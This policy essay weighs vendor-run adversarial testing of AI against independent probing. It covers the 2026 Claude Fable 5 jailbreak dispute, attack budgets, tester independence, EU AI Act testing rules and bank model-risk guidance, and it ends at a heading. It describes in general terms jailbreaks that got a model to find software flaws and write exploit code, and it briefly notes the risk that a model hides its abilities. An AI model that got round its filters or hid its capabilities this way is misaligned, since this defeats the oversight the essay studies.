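# How Regulators Should Weigh Vendor-Run Adversarial Testing Against Independent Probing

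## Adversarial test reports, attack budgets and independence

Adversarial testing means trying to make a system fail or break its own rules. It is mostly called red teaming when the target is an AI system and penetration testing when it is ordinary software. The vendor, meaning the firm that builds or sells the system, usually runs these tests before release and passes on the results. (EU law calls this firm the "provider", medical device law calls it the "manufacturer", and people who write about AI models tend to say "developer".) If the vendor reports that its testers found no serious flaw, the regulator can rely on that, ask the vendor for more, or have someone else attack the system. A clean report may come from a safe system or from a weak test, and the vendor normally decides how strong the test is.

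The US government faced a version of this problem in June 2026. On 9 June the AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a language model with filters against its use in cyberattacks. Anthropic's staff had attacked the filters at length, and the company had then run a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for the flaws they find. SecurityWeek reported that more than 1,000 hours of bounty work had produced no universal jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model past its safety rules for many kinds of forbidden request. Outside red teamers had also found no critical way around the filters. Anthropic called the safeguards "robust enough for a general release", according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*.

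Two days after the release, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the White House that people could get round the filters, according to Cai and Haslett's *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (2026). On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and the more tightly controlled Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationalities in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls*. Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 into identifying software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code that showed how to exploit one, according to Tom's Hardware. Anthropic's officials replied that the technique was fairly simple, worked on other models too and showed no flaw in the safety systems. Katie Moussouris, who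 runs the security firm Luta Security and had seen Amazon's findings, thought the government's response was "way out of line" with them, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after its Center for AI Standards and Innovation had reviewed the safeguards.

This dispute could have arisen without anyone lying. Testers can search for a universal jailbreak for 1,000 hours and truthfully report finding none, even though a narrow technique works. An official who read "no universal jailbreak" as "no jailbreak" misread the result, though the company's phrase about general release made that an easy mistake. AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) quotes Anthropic's later statement that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through "a statutory process that is transparent,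 fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". That request is reasonable, but it doesn't specify which facts to use, who should supply them, or how much each should count.

### What goes into a test, and what stays out of the report

An adversarial test has a target, an attacker's goal, a level of access, a number of attempts and a judge who decides what counts as success. Changing any of these can change the result.

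The target is a particular version of the system. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes the trade-off a vendor faces in choosing that version. Testers who get an early version without safeguards learn what the underlying model can do, but little about the safety of the product customers will use. Only the released system, with its monitoring and enforcement running, fully represents that product, and by then customers already have it. The goal comes from a threat model, an account of who might attack and what they want. Access ranges from an ordinary chat window, to a programming interface that lets testers automate their attacks, to the model's internal workings.

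It matters who judges whether an attack succeeded. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* describes how a hacker announced a prompt-based jailbreak shortly after Fable 5 came out, and Anthropic replied that it was not a real one. They had no agreed scale to settle the dispute. Anthropic has since been drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, which would score a jailbreak by how much capability the attacker gains, how broad that gain is, how easily it could be weaponized and how easily others could discover it, according to Quartz (2026). A common scale would help, but a regulator who adopts this one should know that vendors defined what counts as a failure.

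A report can omit much of this. Ahmad and colleagues' list of what a developer might choose to disclose includes the versions and dates, the categories of testing, the testers' backgrounds and some selected examples, but not hours or attempts. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, complain that public information rarely gives the precise conditions of an evaluation or lets a reader see whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, would have every verification record state the version and its components, the permitted and excluded uses, the controls under test and whatever the evaluators left out. Evaluators would also mark which findings came from tests planned in advance and which from later exploration. Official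 guidance on testing does not yet fill the gap. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), the shared guide from a network of ten governments' testing bodies, puts red teaming outside its scope.

### The attack budget

The attack budget is the attempts, time, computing power, skill, tools and depth of access that a tester may use in an attack. Readers can't interpret the attack success rate, the share of attacks that succeed, without knowing this budget.

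In a hypothetical case, a bank offers customers a chat assistant that must never reveal one customer's details to another. Three teams test the assistant with the same 500 forbidden requests.

| Team | Attack budget | Requests that got through |
|---|---|---|
| A | One day; each request once, as written | 0 of 500 |
| B | One week; software rewords each request up to 50 times | 15 of 500 (3%) |
| C | Two specialists for three weeks, who can see the filter's scores | 400 of 500 (80%) |

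All three teams could truthfully write that they had "tested the assistant against 500 attack scenarios", even though Team A can truthfully file a clean report and Team C has found that the assistant is close to defenceless against a patient expert. Team B can also choose whether to count by request or by attempt. Counted by request, it succeeded on 15 of 500, a rate of 3%. If it made all 50 tries at every request and each of the 15 got through only once, it could instead report 15 successes in 25,000 attempts, a rate of 0.06%.

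The right budget depends on who will attack the assistant in use. Team A roughly matches the effort of a bored customer, but even Team C may fall short of a fraud ring with months to work. Ordinary capability tests have the same problem. NAAIMES warns that a badly chosen prompt "tells you little about what that model could do if prompted appropriately", and leaves open whether cheaper versions of an evaluation count as good practice. Anthropic at least gives a figure, which many vendors do not. Its 1,000 hours are about half a year of one person's working time. Without the number of people, their skill and their access, a regulator still cannot place the figure on a scale like the one above, or estimate the chance that such a test would have caught a serious flaw.

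### Who the testers are

AI researchers commonly call in-house testers first parties, testers working for the vendor under contract second parties, and testers independent of the vendor third parties. International standards define the terms differently. A second party is someone with a user's interest in the product, such as a purchaser, according to Electropedia's *second-party conformity assessment activity* (2013). A third party is independent of both the provider and user interests, according to Electropedia's *third-party conformity assessment activity* (2013). A laboratory hired by the vendor may therefore be called a third party in a certificate but a second party in an AI paper. Amazon fits neither scheme well because it was not testing its own model, but it invests in Anthropic and offers Anthropic's models through its cloud business.

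Independent probing, in the strict sense, is adversarial testing by people the vendor does not employ or control, with scope and conclusions the vendor does not set. Many arrangements meet only part of that definition, so a regulator does better to ask four separate questions: who pays the tester, who selects the tester, who sets the scope and access, and who controls publication.

Tech Policy Press points out that many assessors are small and depend financially on the companies whose products they evaluate. Kalkar and colleagues compare this with credit ratings before 2008, when a bank that failed to get a top rating from one agency could take its securities to another. Payment did damage there because the banks also chose the agency, but a company can pay for a review without choosing the reviewer. In the "skilled person" reviews used by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, the firm under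 review always pays, and the authority may appoint the reviewer itself. Kalkar and colleagues want something similar for AI. Companies would pay into a compulsory fund, and the fund's administrator would pick the evaluator. A company could object only to a documented conflict of interest or a missing qualification. They would also forbid paying evaluators more for finding more failures, as bug bounties do. Bounties give evaluators a strong incentive to look hard, but also some reason to exaggerate.

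Scope and access are harder to see from outside. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes authority over an evaluation's design from control of the computing power, data, funding and model access it runs on. In the twelve African evaluation projects it studied, authority over design never brought more than partial independence where someone else controlled the resources. The paper also examines joint tests by national AI safety institutes. In one 2025 test, Kenyan researchers built new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but there is no record that they ran the models themselves. The sample is small and the coding rests on published documents, but the mechanism is plain enough. A tester who needs the vendor's permission for continued access is not free to follow an awkward finding. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) therefore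 recommends that evaluators agree their access rights before a review begins, with a procedure for requesting more, and warns against giving developers too much control over evaluators' notes.

None of this matters unless the findings are disclosed. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. A regulator does not need full publication if it receives the full report. Kalkar and colleagues propose roughly this arrangement. The company and an oversight body would receive the complete findings, as would the regulator where something needs correcting, and a public statement would describe what the evaluators tested, the overall result and its limits. They would also make "insufficient evidence" a valid finding, so that a vendor gains nothing by withholding access, and this rule deserves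 wider use.

### What vendors and outsiders each bring

In-house testing has practical advantages. A vendor's staff can attack the model before it has any safeguards, read the filter's scores and the training records, and start as soon as the model exists. They can also repair what they find, whereas an outsider can report a flaw but cannot retrain the model. Ahmad and colleagues recount that red teamers working with OpenAI on its image generator DALL-E found "visual synonyms" that slipped past the defences against sexually explicit pictures, and that OpenAI strengthened those defences before release. (Those red teamers were outside experts working within the vendor's process, so the example supports both in-house and independent testing.) After Amazon's finding, Anthropic trained a new filter against the technique, though it concedes that the filter flags more harmless requests during routine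 coding. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the large developers' industry body, describes a process in which internal teams assess first, and third parties may then confirm their claims and add expertise and methodological independence.

Outsiders have different incentives and, often, different ideas. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) discusses three criticisms of in-house teams: that they know too much about what they are testing, that they prefer the developer's categories of harm to those a user might name, and that their members are too alike. One remedy the paper describes is a 2024 exercise with the US standards agency NIST, open to any adult resident, in which 457 people enrolled to attack three language models. Participants tried to get harmful advice from a meal planner, errors from a travel adviser and spoilers from a film guide. This kind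 of exercise increases the variety of testers more than the depth of their attacks. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adds speed and throughput to the advantages of outside testing, since a vendor cannot foresee every setting in which people will use its system.

Outside testing also adds credibility, though not automatically. Kalkar and colleagues admit that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with the developers' own staff and contractors, who often share a view of which risks matter. The advocates on both sides also have interests in the debate. Rumman Chowdhury, who co-wrote two of the papers above, has led Humane Intelligence, which organises public red teaming. She told a Stanford workshop that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves", according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*.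 The Frontier Model Forum represents the firms being tested. Some systems don't need outside evaluation. Kalkar and colleagues would have an independent evaluator test a model that screens job applicants, but perhaps not the same model when it drafts emails.

### How much governments leave to self-assessment

Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues reviewed the rules of twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU, Britain, Japan, India, Brazil and Kenya, for *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026). By the end of July 2026 they had found 136 provisions on evaluating general-purpose AI or verifying claims about it, in sixteen of the twenty. They recorded self-assessment in 90 of these, about two thirds. Thirty allow assessment by an independent third party, and the two groups overlap because some instruments offer a choice. Only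 six of the 136 are in binding law, and only two of those six, one in the EU and one in South Korea, impose a duty on the model's developer. Most provisions name a type of test but give no threshold, benchmark or condition for failure, which in practice leaves the attack budget to whoever runs the test.

These counts of legal text leave out the United States and China, come from a non-random sample, and do not measure what firms or officials do in practice. "Self-assessment" also covers organisations that only use a model, since 43 provisions apply to deployers and 40 to providers. Where drafters asked for independence, they mostly borrowed the idea from financial supervision and data protection. For example, the central bank of the United Arab Emirates calls for qualified outsiders to review the cybersecurity of its licensees' AI suppliers every year.

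Banking is a useful comparison because supervisors have long let firms test their own models but insisted that the people who check a model did not build it. Some of those firms have also failed publicly. Medical devices are another useful comparison because manufacturers supply much of the safety evidence and, in Europe, usually choose and pay the outside body that assesses it.

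## What EU law says about who may test AI systems

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, puts testing duties on vendors of high-risk AI systems and on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. High-risk systems include AI for hiring, credit scoring, policing and biometric identification, and AI used as a safety component in products such as medical devices and lifts. Before selling a high-risk system, the vendor must show through a conformity assessment that it meets the Act's requirements, including those for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. General-purpose models need no approval before release, but the developer of a model with systemic risk must conduct and document adversarial testing.

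The requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law (2026/1744) in force since 27 July, postponed most of them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Systems already on sale by those dates are mostly exempt unless the vendor significantly changes their design. The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025.

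### When an outsider must assess a high-risk system

Article 43 of the EU AI Act sets the assessment procedure for each kind of high-risk system. Some procedures involve a notified body, an organisation that an EU state has designated to assess products.

| High-risk system | Procedure | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics, official standards fully applied | Annex VI or Annex VII, as the vendor chooses | The vendor or a notified body |
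| Biometrics, standards missing or only partly applied | Annex VII | A notified body |
| Seven other listed fields, including hiring, education and policing | Annex VI | The vendor |
| AI in regulated products such as medical devices, toys and lifts | The product law's own procedure, plus parts of Annex VII | Usually a notified body |

Annex VI describes internal control, in which the vendor does all the checking. The vendor verifies that its quality management system (its procedures for design, testing and monitoring) meets the Act. It checks its technical file against the legal requirements, then confirms that its development process and plans for monitoring the product match the file. Nobody outside the firm has to read the test results before sale, though national authorities can demand the file.

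That file should be fairly full, because Annex IV of the Act requires test logs and all test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible. A vendor that ran five rounds of attacks and was satisfied only with the last should therefore have five reports on file, which makes selective reporting harder. But the vendor still decides which attacks were tests and which were debugging, and an official who doesn't ask for the file won't see it. The Omnibus also lets small and medium-sized firms, and somewhat larger ones, supply the file's contents in a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept.

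Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) add in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* that internal control involves a single check of the quality system, with no outside surveillance afterwards. But under Annex VII, the notified body returns for periodic audits and may run more tests during them. The Commission can move the seven self-assessed fields to Annex VII without new legislation. In deciding whether to do so, it must consider how well internal control has worked and whether there are enough notified bodies to do the work.

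For biometrics, the choice of procedure depends on harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. If a vendor follows one, the law presumes that its system meets the requirements that standard covers. The vendor must use a notified body if no such standard exists and the Commission has issued no "common specifications" in its place. A notified body is also required if the vendor has applied only part of the standard, or has not applied common specifications that exist. Where the Commission has published a standard with a restriction, the vendor needs the notified body only for the restricted part.

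Outside assessment of biometric systems could shrink as the standards arrive, because vendors that must now use a notified body will be able to assess themselves once they can follow a complete set of standards. Replacing outside assessment this way makes sense if the standards fix how hard a vendor must attack its own system. If they require only a documented robustness test, the vendor avoids outside assessment and still controls the attack budget.

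The harmonised standards for high-risk AI systems are late. The European Commission listed their absence among the obstacles to applying the Act when it proposed the Omnibus in November 2025, and the final law gives the same reason. Team-NB, the association of Europe's medical device notified bodies, expects the delay to make assessments more complex. Standards on robustness and cybersecurity matter most for adversarial testing, because Article 15 of the Act requires only an "appropriate" level of each. The article lists some attacks that vendors should guard against, including poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause a model to make mistakes, but doesn't set a number of attempts or a pass mark. The Omnibus also lets a system satisfy Article 15's cybersecurity requirements by meeting certain conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products.

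### AI inside regulated products

AI in a regulated product usually goes through the assessment the product law already prescribes, with the AI Act's requirements added. An AI safety component counts as high-risk only if the product law requires a third party to assess the product. Jacobs and colleagues criticise this rule because lawmakers sorted most of these products by danger before anyone considered adding AI to them. Adding AI can make a product riskier without moving it into the class that needs an outside assessor.

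Some product laws let a manufacturer skip third-party assessment if it follows harmonised standards. On a literal reading, AI in such a product would not be high-risk, because outside assessment is not strictly required. Jacobs and colleagues argue that the AI is high-risk, and that the manufacturer may skip third-party assessment only if it also follows standards covering the AI requirements. Otherwise, they point out, the part of Article 43 that sets this condition would have no purpose. The Omnibus seems to support their reading, because its new wording refers to manufacturers of high-risk products who keep the option to rely on standards. That wording would make little sense if having the option took their products out of the high-risk class.

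The Omnibus also reduced what these assessments may cover. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where product law already gives equal or better protection, and it may then limit the matching AI Act requirements, including those on robustness. This part of the regime no longer applies to machinery. Instead, the Commission will add AI requirements to the EU's machinery law, to apply by August 2028. The Omnibus lists the parts of the AI Act that those requirements must reflect, but it omits Annex VII, which includes the duty on notified bodies to test. The machinery law's own procedures will therefore determine whether outsiders test AI safety functions in machines.

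### The notified body's duty to test

Under Annex VII, the notified body starts from the vendor's file. It has full access to the training, validation and testing data, where relevant and within the limits of its task (point 4.3). Under point 4.4, it may require more evidence or more tests from the vendor, and if the vendor's tests still don't satisfy it, it "shall itself directly carry out adequate tests, as appropriate". It can also get access to the trained model, including its parameters (the numbers that determine the model's behaviour), but only on a reasoned request and after all other reasonable means have proved insufficient (point 4.5).

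Suppose a firm sells cameras that recognise banned fans at stadium gates. In its file, the firm reports that 200 people in hats, glasses and masks each tried once to get past, and that the system caught 198. The notified body could ask for the footage, check who the 200 people were and tell the firm to try printed patterns designed to confuse face recognition. If the firm tried only three patterns and reported that the system passed, the body would have to consider running its own test. A tester with the model's parameters can calculate an effective pattern instead of guessing, but under point 4.5 the body gets the parameters only as a last resort.

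The notified bodies that would do this testing describe the duty more loosely. Team-NB's *European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) states that notified bodies "may carry out additional testing on their own or commission tests", citing point 4.4 together with point 5.3, which covers tests during later audits. "May" is right for point 5.3, but point 4.4 uses "shall", though "as appropriate" leaves the body considerable discretion. Commissioning a laboratory is hard to reconcile with the words "itself directly" in point 4.4, but Article 33 of the Act lets notified bodies subcontract if the vendor agrees. If bodies subcontract testing, a vendor could object to the laboratory most likely to break its system.

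A larger dispute arose over AI in regulated products. The Commission's original Omnibus proposal replaced the references to points 4.3 to 4.5 in the rules for these products with an assessment of the vendor's quality system. BSI (2026), a British-based certification group with a notified body in the Netherlands, wanted the references restored. It warned that bias, gaps in the data and misuse of data could go undetected if notified bodies could no longer review or test datasets. BSI sells these assessments, so it had a commercial interest in restoring the references as well as a safety concern. It also understated the loss by describing it mainly as one of access to data, when points 4.4 and 4.5 cover tests of the system and access to the model.

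Jacobs and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a narrower argument. They work for Germany's national accreditation body, which checks the competence of assessors and so has its own stake in the system. Under the original Act, some product procedures allowed a body to examine the AI system without examining the organisation behind it. Under the proposal, where a product law relies on quality assurance alone, a body could instead have approved the organisation without testing the system. They thought both checks were necessary, because a system that keeps learning can change after a one-off inspection, and good procedures on paper do not show that a particular system works.

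Article 43(3) of the final law now applies Annex VII's points on the quality system and its surveillance, and it also keeps points 4.3 to 4.5. The proposal to reduce outside testing therefore failed, except for machinery. A note from the Council of the EU presents the article's list of points as a clarification.

Notified bodies may still struggle to do the tests. Team-NB warns that they will need good test data from sources other than the manufacturer, and that this will be hard to get. A planned European system for sharing health data could help but will not be ready in time. A body without its own data will probably re-run the vendor's tests, which can catch errors in the vendor's arithmetic but not cases the vendor left out. BSI concedes that authorities approved existing bodies for their skill in other areas, such as medical devices, without checking whether their staff could assess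 AI. Even so, it wants approval for AI work to be an extension of a body's existing designation, which would cost BSI less than starting again. Team-NB expects designation to begin only in early 2027, which would leave less than two years to approve the bodies and then assess the products.

### Who chooses and pays the notified body

Under Annex VII, the vendor may choose any notified body and ordinarily pays for the assessment. The Act removes this choice only for biometric systems that police, immigration or asylum authorities, or EU institutions will use. For those systems, a public market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

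The Act puts some limits on shopping around for a lenient notified body. The vendor must declare in writing that it has not lodged the same application with another body. Under Article 45, notified bodies must tell one another when they refuse, suspend or withdraw a certificate. A vendor that fails with a strict body therefore cannot quietly take the same file to a lenient one, as banks once could with credit ratings. These rules do less to stop a vendor from choosing a lenient body first. Vendors may avoid a body known for running its own attacks, and if they never apply to it, it has no refusal to report.

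For some high-risk AI systems, the Omnibus has the Commission choose the assessor and the vendor pay it directly. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models, now also supervises AI systems that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model, and AI in very large online platforms and search engines. Some sectors are excluded. If such a system is high-risk and needs a third-party assessment, Article 75(1e) makes the AI Office responsible for the assessment and the tests. The Commission must entrust this work to a notified body, which acts on the Commission's behalf and can lose the job immediately if it performs badly.

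The vendor pays an assessor it did not choose, as in some of Britain's skilled-person reviews, so it cannot reward a lenient assessor by hiring it again. In practice, the provision will apply to few systems, mainly biometric ones, such as an emotion-recognition tool that a model developer builds on its own model. AI in regulated products is mostly excluded, and most other high-risk systems need no third-party assessment.

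BSI asked how the Commission would select notified bodies under the draft and whether a favourable assessment would replace the ordinary certificate. The final text does not fully resolve either question. It does specify that the assessments must verify whether the AI system may go on sale, and it changes "may entrust" to "shall entrust", so the Commission must use notified bodies for them. BSI, which stands to gain from this change, had asked for the bodies' role to be a fixed part of the regulatory system. The AI Office can also appoint its own independent experts and auditors when it monitors these AI systems.

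### General-purpose models: the duty to attack and the duty to report

The EU AI Act classes a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if its capabilities are among the most advanced. It presumes this when training has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Article 55 requires the developer of such a model to evaluate it with state-of-the-art protocols and tools, which includes "conducting and documenting adversarial testing of the model" to find and reduce systemic risks. The article does not require an outside tester. Recital 114, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, mentions internal or independent external testing "as appropriate", which leaves the choice open.

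For models with systemic risk, Annex XI requires the developer to record a detailed description of its evaluation strategies and results, including the criteria, the metrics and the method for finding limitations. Where applicable, the developer must also describe in detail the measures taken for "internal and/or external adversarial testing". The AI Office can request this documentation. Unless the Office also asked for the hours spent or the number of attempts made, a developer could leave them out and still meet the wording by describing how it organised its red teaming.

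The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, goes further. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with Article 55. Other developers have to show this by other adequate means.

The Code's chapter on safety and security requires signatories to have independent external evaluators test the model, in addition to their own staff. An "independent external" evaluator has no financial, operational or management dependence on the signatory or its subsidiaries and associates, and is free from their control in reaching conclusions. This is close to independent probing but leaves two gaps. The definition protects the evaluator's conclusions but does not stop the signatory from setting the scope of the work. It also rules out financial dependence but not fees, and the two are hard to tell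 apart when a small evaluator has one large client.

Appendix 3.5 of the Code lets a developer skip outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model whose risk has already been judged acceptable. The second is when the developer looked early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found none. In the second case, the developer must account for the extra uncertainty when it judges whether the risk is acceptable.

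The exemption for similar models is more troubling, because the developer makes the comparison itself. If the developer's tests underestimate what the new model can do, the model will look no more dangerous than the old one, and the developer won't bring in the outside evaluators who might have caught the mistake. The exemption for developers who can't find a qualified evaluator is easier to defend, because there are so few. But the Code requires evaluators to have expertise in the particular risk, be skilled at evaluating models, handle information securely and promise confidentiality. A developer that reads those conditions strictly could rule out most applicants.

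Evaluators who get the work should receive adequate access, information, time and other resources. Signatories must not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of the evaluators' test runs without permission. Otherwise, a developer could read the attacks as they arrive and block those exact prompts without fixing the underlying weakness. After release, signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their models to look for systemic risks.

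The Code also requires companies to give the AI Office more information than Annex XI does. When a signatory puts a model on the EU market, it must send the Office a report that includes randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from its evaluations. The report must also describe the access and other resources that internal teams and outside evaluators had, or justify the absence of outside evaluators if none took part. This description of resources is the closest the EU rules come to requiring a statement of the attack budget. An official could use it to ask why the outside team had, for instance, two weeks when the internal team had six months.

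### One attacker with a fixed budget

The Code requires signatories to use at least state-of-the-art techniques for elicitation, which means getting a model to show what it can do, and to reduce the risk that the model hides its abilities. They may need to rewrite prompts, give the model tools, allow it more computing time or train it further. Their effort must at least match what a realistic misuser could manage, and the test setting must match the way people will use the model.

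This standard is sensible because it ties the test to the threat. But it lets the developer decide who the realistic misusers are, so an official would have to challenge that threat model before challenging the result.

The Code is much more specific about security. Signatories must protect their models against theft and unauthorised access, and their defences should withstand an attack by about ten experienced professionals working for several months with up to EUR 1 million. If "several months" means six, that is five years of work for one person, or roughly ten times the 1,000 hours of bounty work on Claude Fable 5.

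The two figures describe different attacks. Breaking into a company's servers to steal a model usually takes more people and time than prompting the model to break its safety rules, and the Code does not require red teamers to spend EUR 1 million on jailbreaks. The security rule is a useful example of how a regulator can specify a team size, a duration and a budget. A company that tested its defences with two people for a fortnight could not plausibly claim to have met that rule. Regulators could set similar figures for jailbreaks or for attempts to fool a biometric system, but would have to raise them as automated attacks get cheaper.

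### When the Commission tests a model itself

Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model directly. It may do so to check compliance when the documents it has requested from the developer are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. Before asking for access, the Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal testing and safeguards. These evaluations are discretionary, so no model has to pass one before release. The Office also usually starts from the developer's own account, so it may never test a model whose report looks complete.

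If the Office goes ahead, it can get far more access than a notified body normally can. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, lets the Commission demand access to source code, to the model's weights (its parameters) and to the infrastructure that hosts it, and inspect and change the system's state while testers interact with it. Access can extend to every level that the developer gives its own employees. The Commission may also set minimum speeds and volumes, which prevent a developer from granting access that is too slow for thousands of automated attempts. It can also order the developer to switch off any logging that would record the testing, as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require.

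In principle, this removes much of the usual advantage of in-house teams. The developer's staff still know the model better, and an outside expert could spend much of the available time learning unfamiliar infrastructure. The regulation requires the developer to remove constraints that materially impede the evaluation, but it does not set how long the evaluation should last or how much the Commission should spend on it.

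The Commission may hire independent experts for these evaluations, and it chooses them itself. It can run an open call, keep a standing list or appoint members of the scientific panel directly. In judging independence, it must consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, as well as contracts over at least the previous 12 months with the developer under evaluation or any other provider. It must also consider previous evaluation work for the Commission. This is a useful precaution, because an expert who depends on the Commission for income may also want to please it.

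None of these ties automatically disqualifies an expert. The Commission must consider them, and it can look back further than 12 months or decide that an old contract does not matter. Some flexibility is necessary, because a ban on everyone who had recently worked for a developer could exclude most of the people able to do the job. The drawback is that outsiders will have to trust the Commission's judgement in each case. A developer can object to an expert with reasons, but the Commission may end the appointment on that ground only if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert fails the criteria. This makes it hard for a developer to remove a tester merely for being inconvenient.

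If the danger is urgent, the Commission can order interim measures based on preliminary evidence of an infringement, before making a full finding. These measures may include keeping a model off the market.

### What the vendor still decides

For most high-risk systems, the vendor decides who attacks the system, with what access and for how long. Article 9 of the Act requires testing before sale against metrics and thresholds that are defined in advance and suited to the system's purpose. Setting the threshold in advance stops a vendor from choosing a pass mark after seeing the score, but the vendor still chooses the threshold and can meet even a strict one by using a weak attack. The stadium firm, for example, could commit in advance to catching 98% of disguised fans, then pass by testing only hats and sunglasses.

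A notified body could refuse to accept that test, and in biometrics and regulated products this is the main protection the Act offers. It depends on how the body interprets "adequate tests", which Annex VII does not define. To use this power fully, the body could specify how many attackers the vendor should use, what skills they need, how long they should try and whether they may see the model's scores, then report those conditions alongside the result. The Act neither prevents nor requires this, and a vendor that dislikes the demand can take its next product to another body.

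For general-purpose models, the Code entitles the AI Office to a description of the resources used in testing and lets it ask for more samples. Article 92 lets the Office repeat a test with a larger budget. The developer still decides what kind of misuser is realistic, selects most of the outside evaluators, and judges whether its new model is similar enough to an old one to need no outside evaluation.

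## What bank supervision says about who may test models

A large bank relies on models to predict which borrowers will default, estimate how much its traders could lose the next day, and flag payments that look like money laundering. It builds many of these models itself, which makes it both vendor and user, and its own staff usually test them.

### Validators on the bank's own payroll

The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7, attributes the danger that supervisors call model risk to two main causes. A model can contain a fundamental error, or people can misuse a sound model because they misunderstand its limits. The Federal Reserve issued the letter jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks.

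The agencies' remedy was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limitations and get them fixed. They wrote that it depends on "incentives, competence, and influence". Suppose a bank's mortgage team builds a model that predicts 2% of new borrowers will default within a year. A validator whose bonus grows with mortgage sales has a reason to accept that figure. A validator who doesn't know mortgages may miss that all the data came from years of rising house prices. If a competent and disinterested validator spots the problem but reports to the head of mortgage lending, the model may still not get fixed.

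Under SR 11-7, validators were generally staff who neither built nor used the model and had no stake in whether it passed. Developers could do some of the validation, but an independent party had to review that work critically and run further checks. Banks were also to review every model at least once a year.

The bank employs its validators and decides what they examine, so their work is not independent probing. The arrangement only ensures that whoever judges the model gains nothing if it passes. An AI vendor's red team could meet the same standard if its members' pay didn't depend on the launch and its head could delay a release. A regulator could check much of that from an organisation chart and a bonus scheme.

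Validation also differs from adversarial testing in its aim, which is to find honest errors. Validators assess whether the model's design, assumptions and data make sense, and they monitor whether it still works as markets and customers change. They also do outcomes analysis, which compares the model's output with what happened. If 3.5% of the mortgage borrowers default instead of the predicted 2%, and that gap exceeds the limit the bank set in advance, the bank should adjust or rebuild the model. A validator could do all of this well without ever asking whether applicants could learn to fill in the form in a way that fools the model.

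### What changed in April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with the shorter SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps effective challenge and the same three elements of validation. Validation still generally comes before a model's first use, but a bank with an urgent need may use the model sooner if it pays closer attention to the model's limitations and sets suitable controls. The timing of reviews now depends on the model rather than a fixed annual schedule.

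The agencies also softened their position on independence. Challengers still need "sufficient independence to maintain objectivity", but the agencies now say the quality of validation depends on the rigor of the review "rather than on organizational structure". Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two texts, calls this a notable shift. The 2011 guidance discussed in detail separate reporting lines, pay, and validators' explicit authority to challenge developers.

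The change is defensible, since a separate department that fills in checklists adds little and a small team may be unable to split itself in two. But the new wording makes the examiner's job harder, because finding out who reports to whom takes an afternoon, while judging the rigour of a review means redoing part of it. The wording doesn't abandon separation altogether, since the agencies still tell banks to watch for conflicts of interest between the groups that develop and validate models.

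The agencies also made the guidance explicitly non-binding. A bank that ignores it will not face "supervisory criticism" for that alone, although supervisors can still act against violations of law and unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. According to the law firm Davis Polk, examiners had long treated the 2011 guidance as if it had the force of law. If a bank now lets developers validate their own models, it departs from what the agencies describe as sound practice, but an examiner who objects would have to show that the arrangement is unlawful, unsafe or unsound.

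The guidance is also aimed at fewer banks. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to those with more than $30 billion in assets, whereas Orrick puts the earlier guide's threshold at $1 billion. A smaller bank with many complex models may still need to follow the principles. The definition of a model is now narrower, covering only "complex" quantitative methods and leaving out simple spreadsheet arithmetic and rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it.

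### Models a bank cannot see inside

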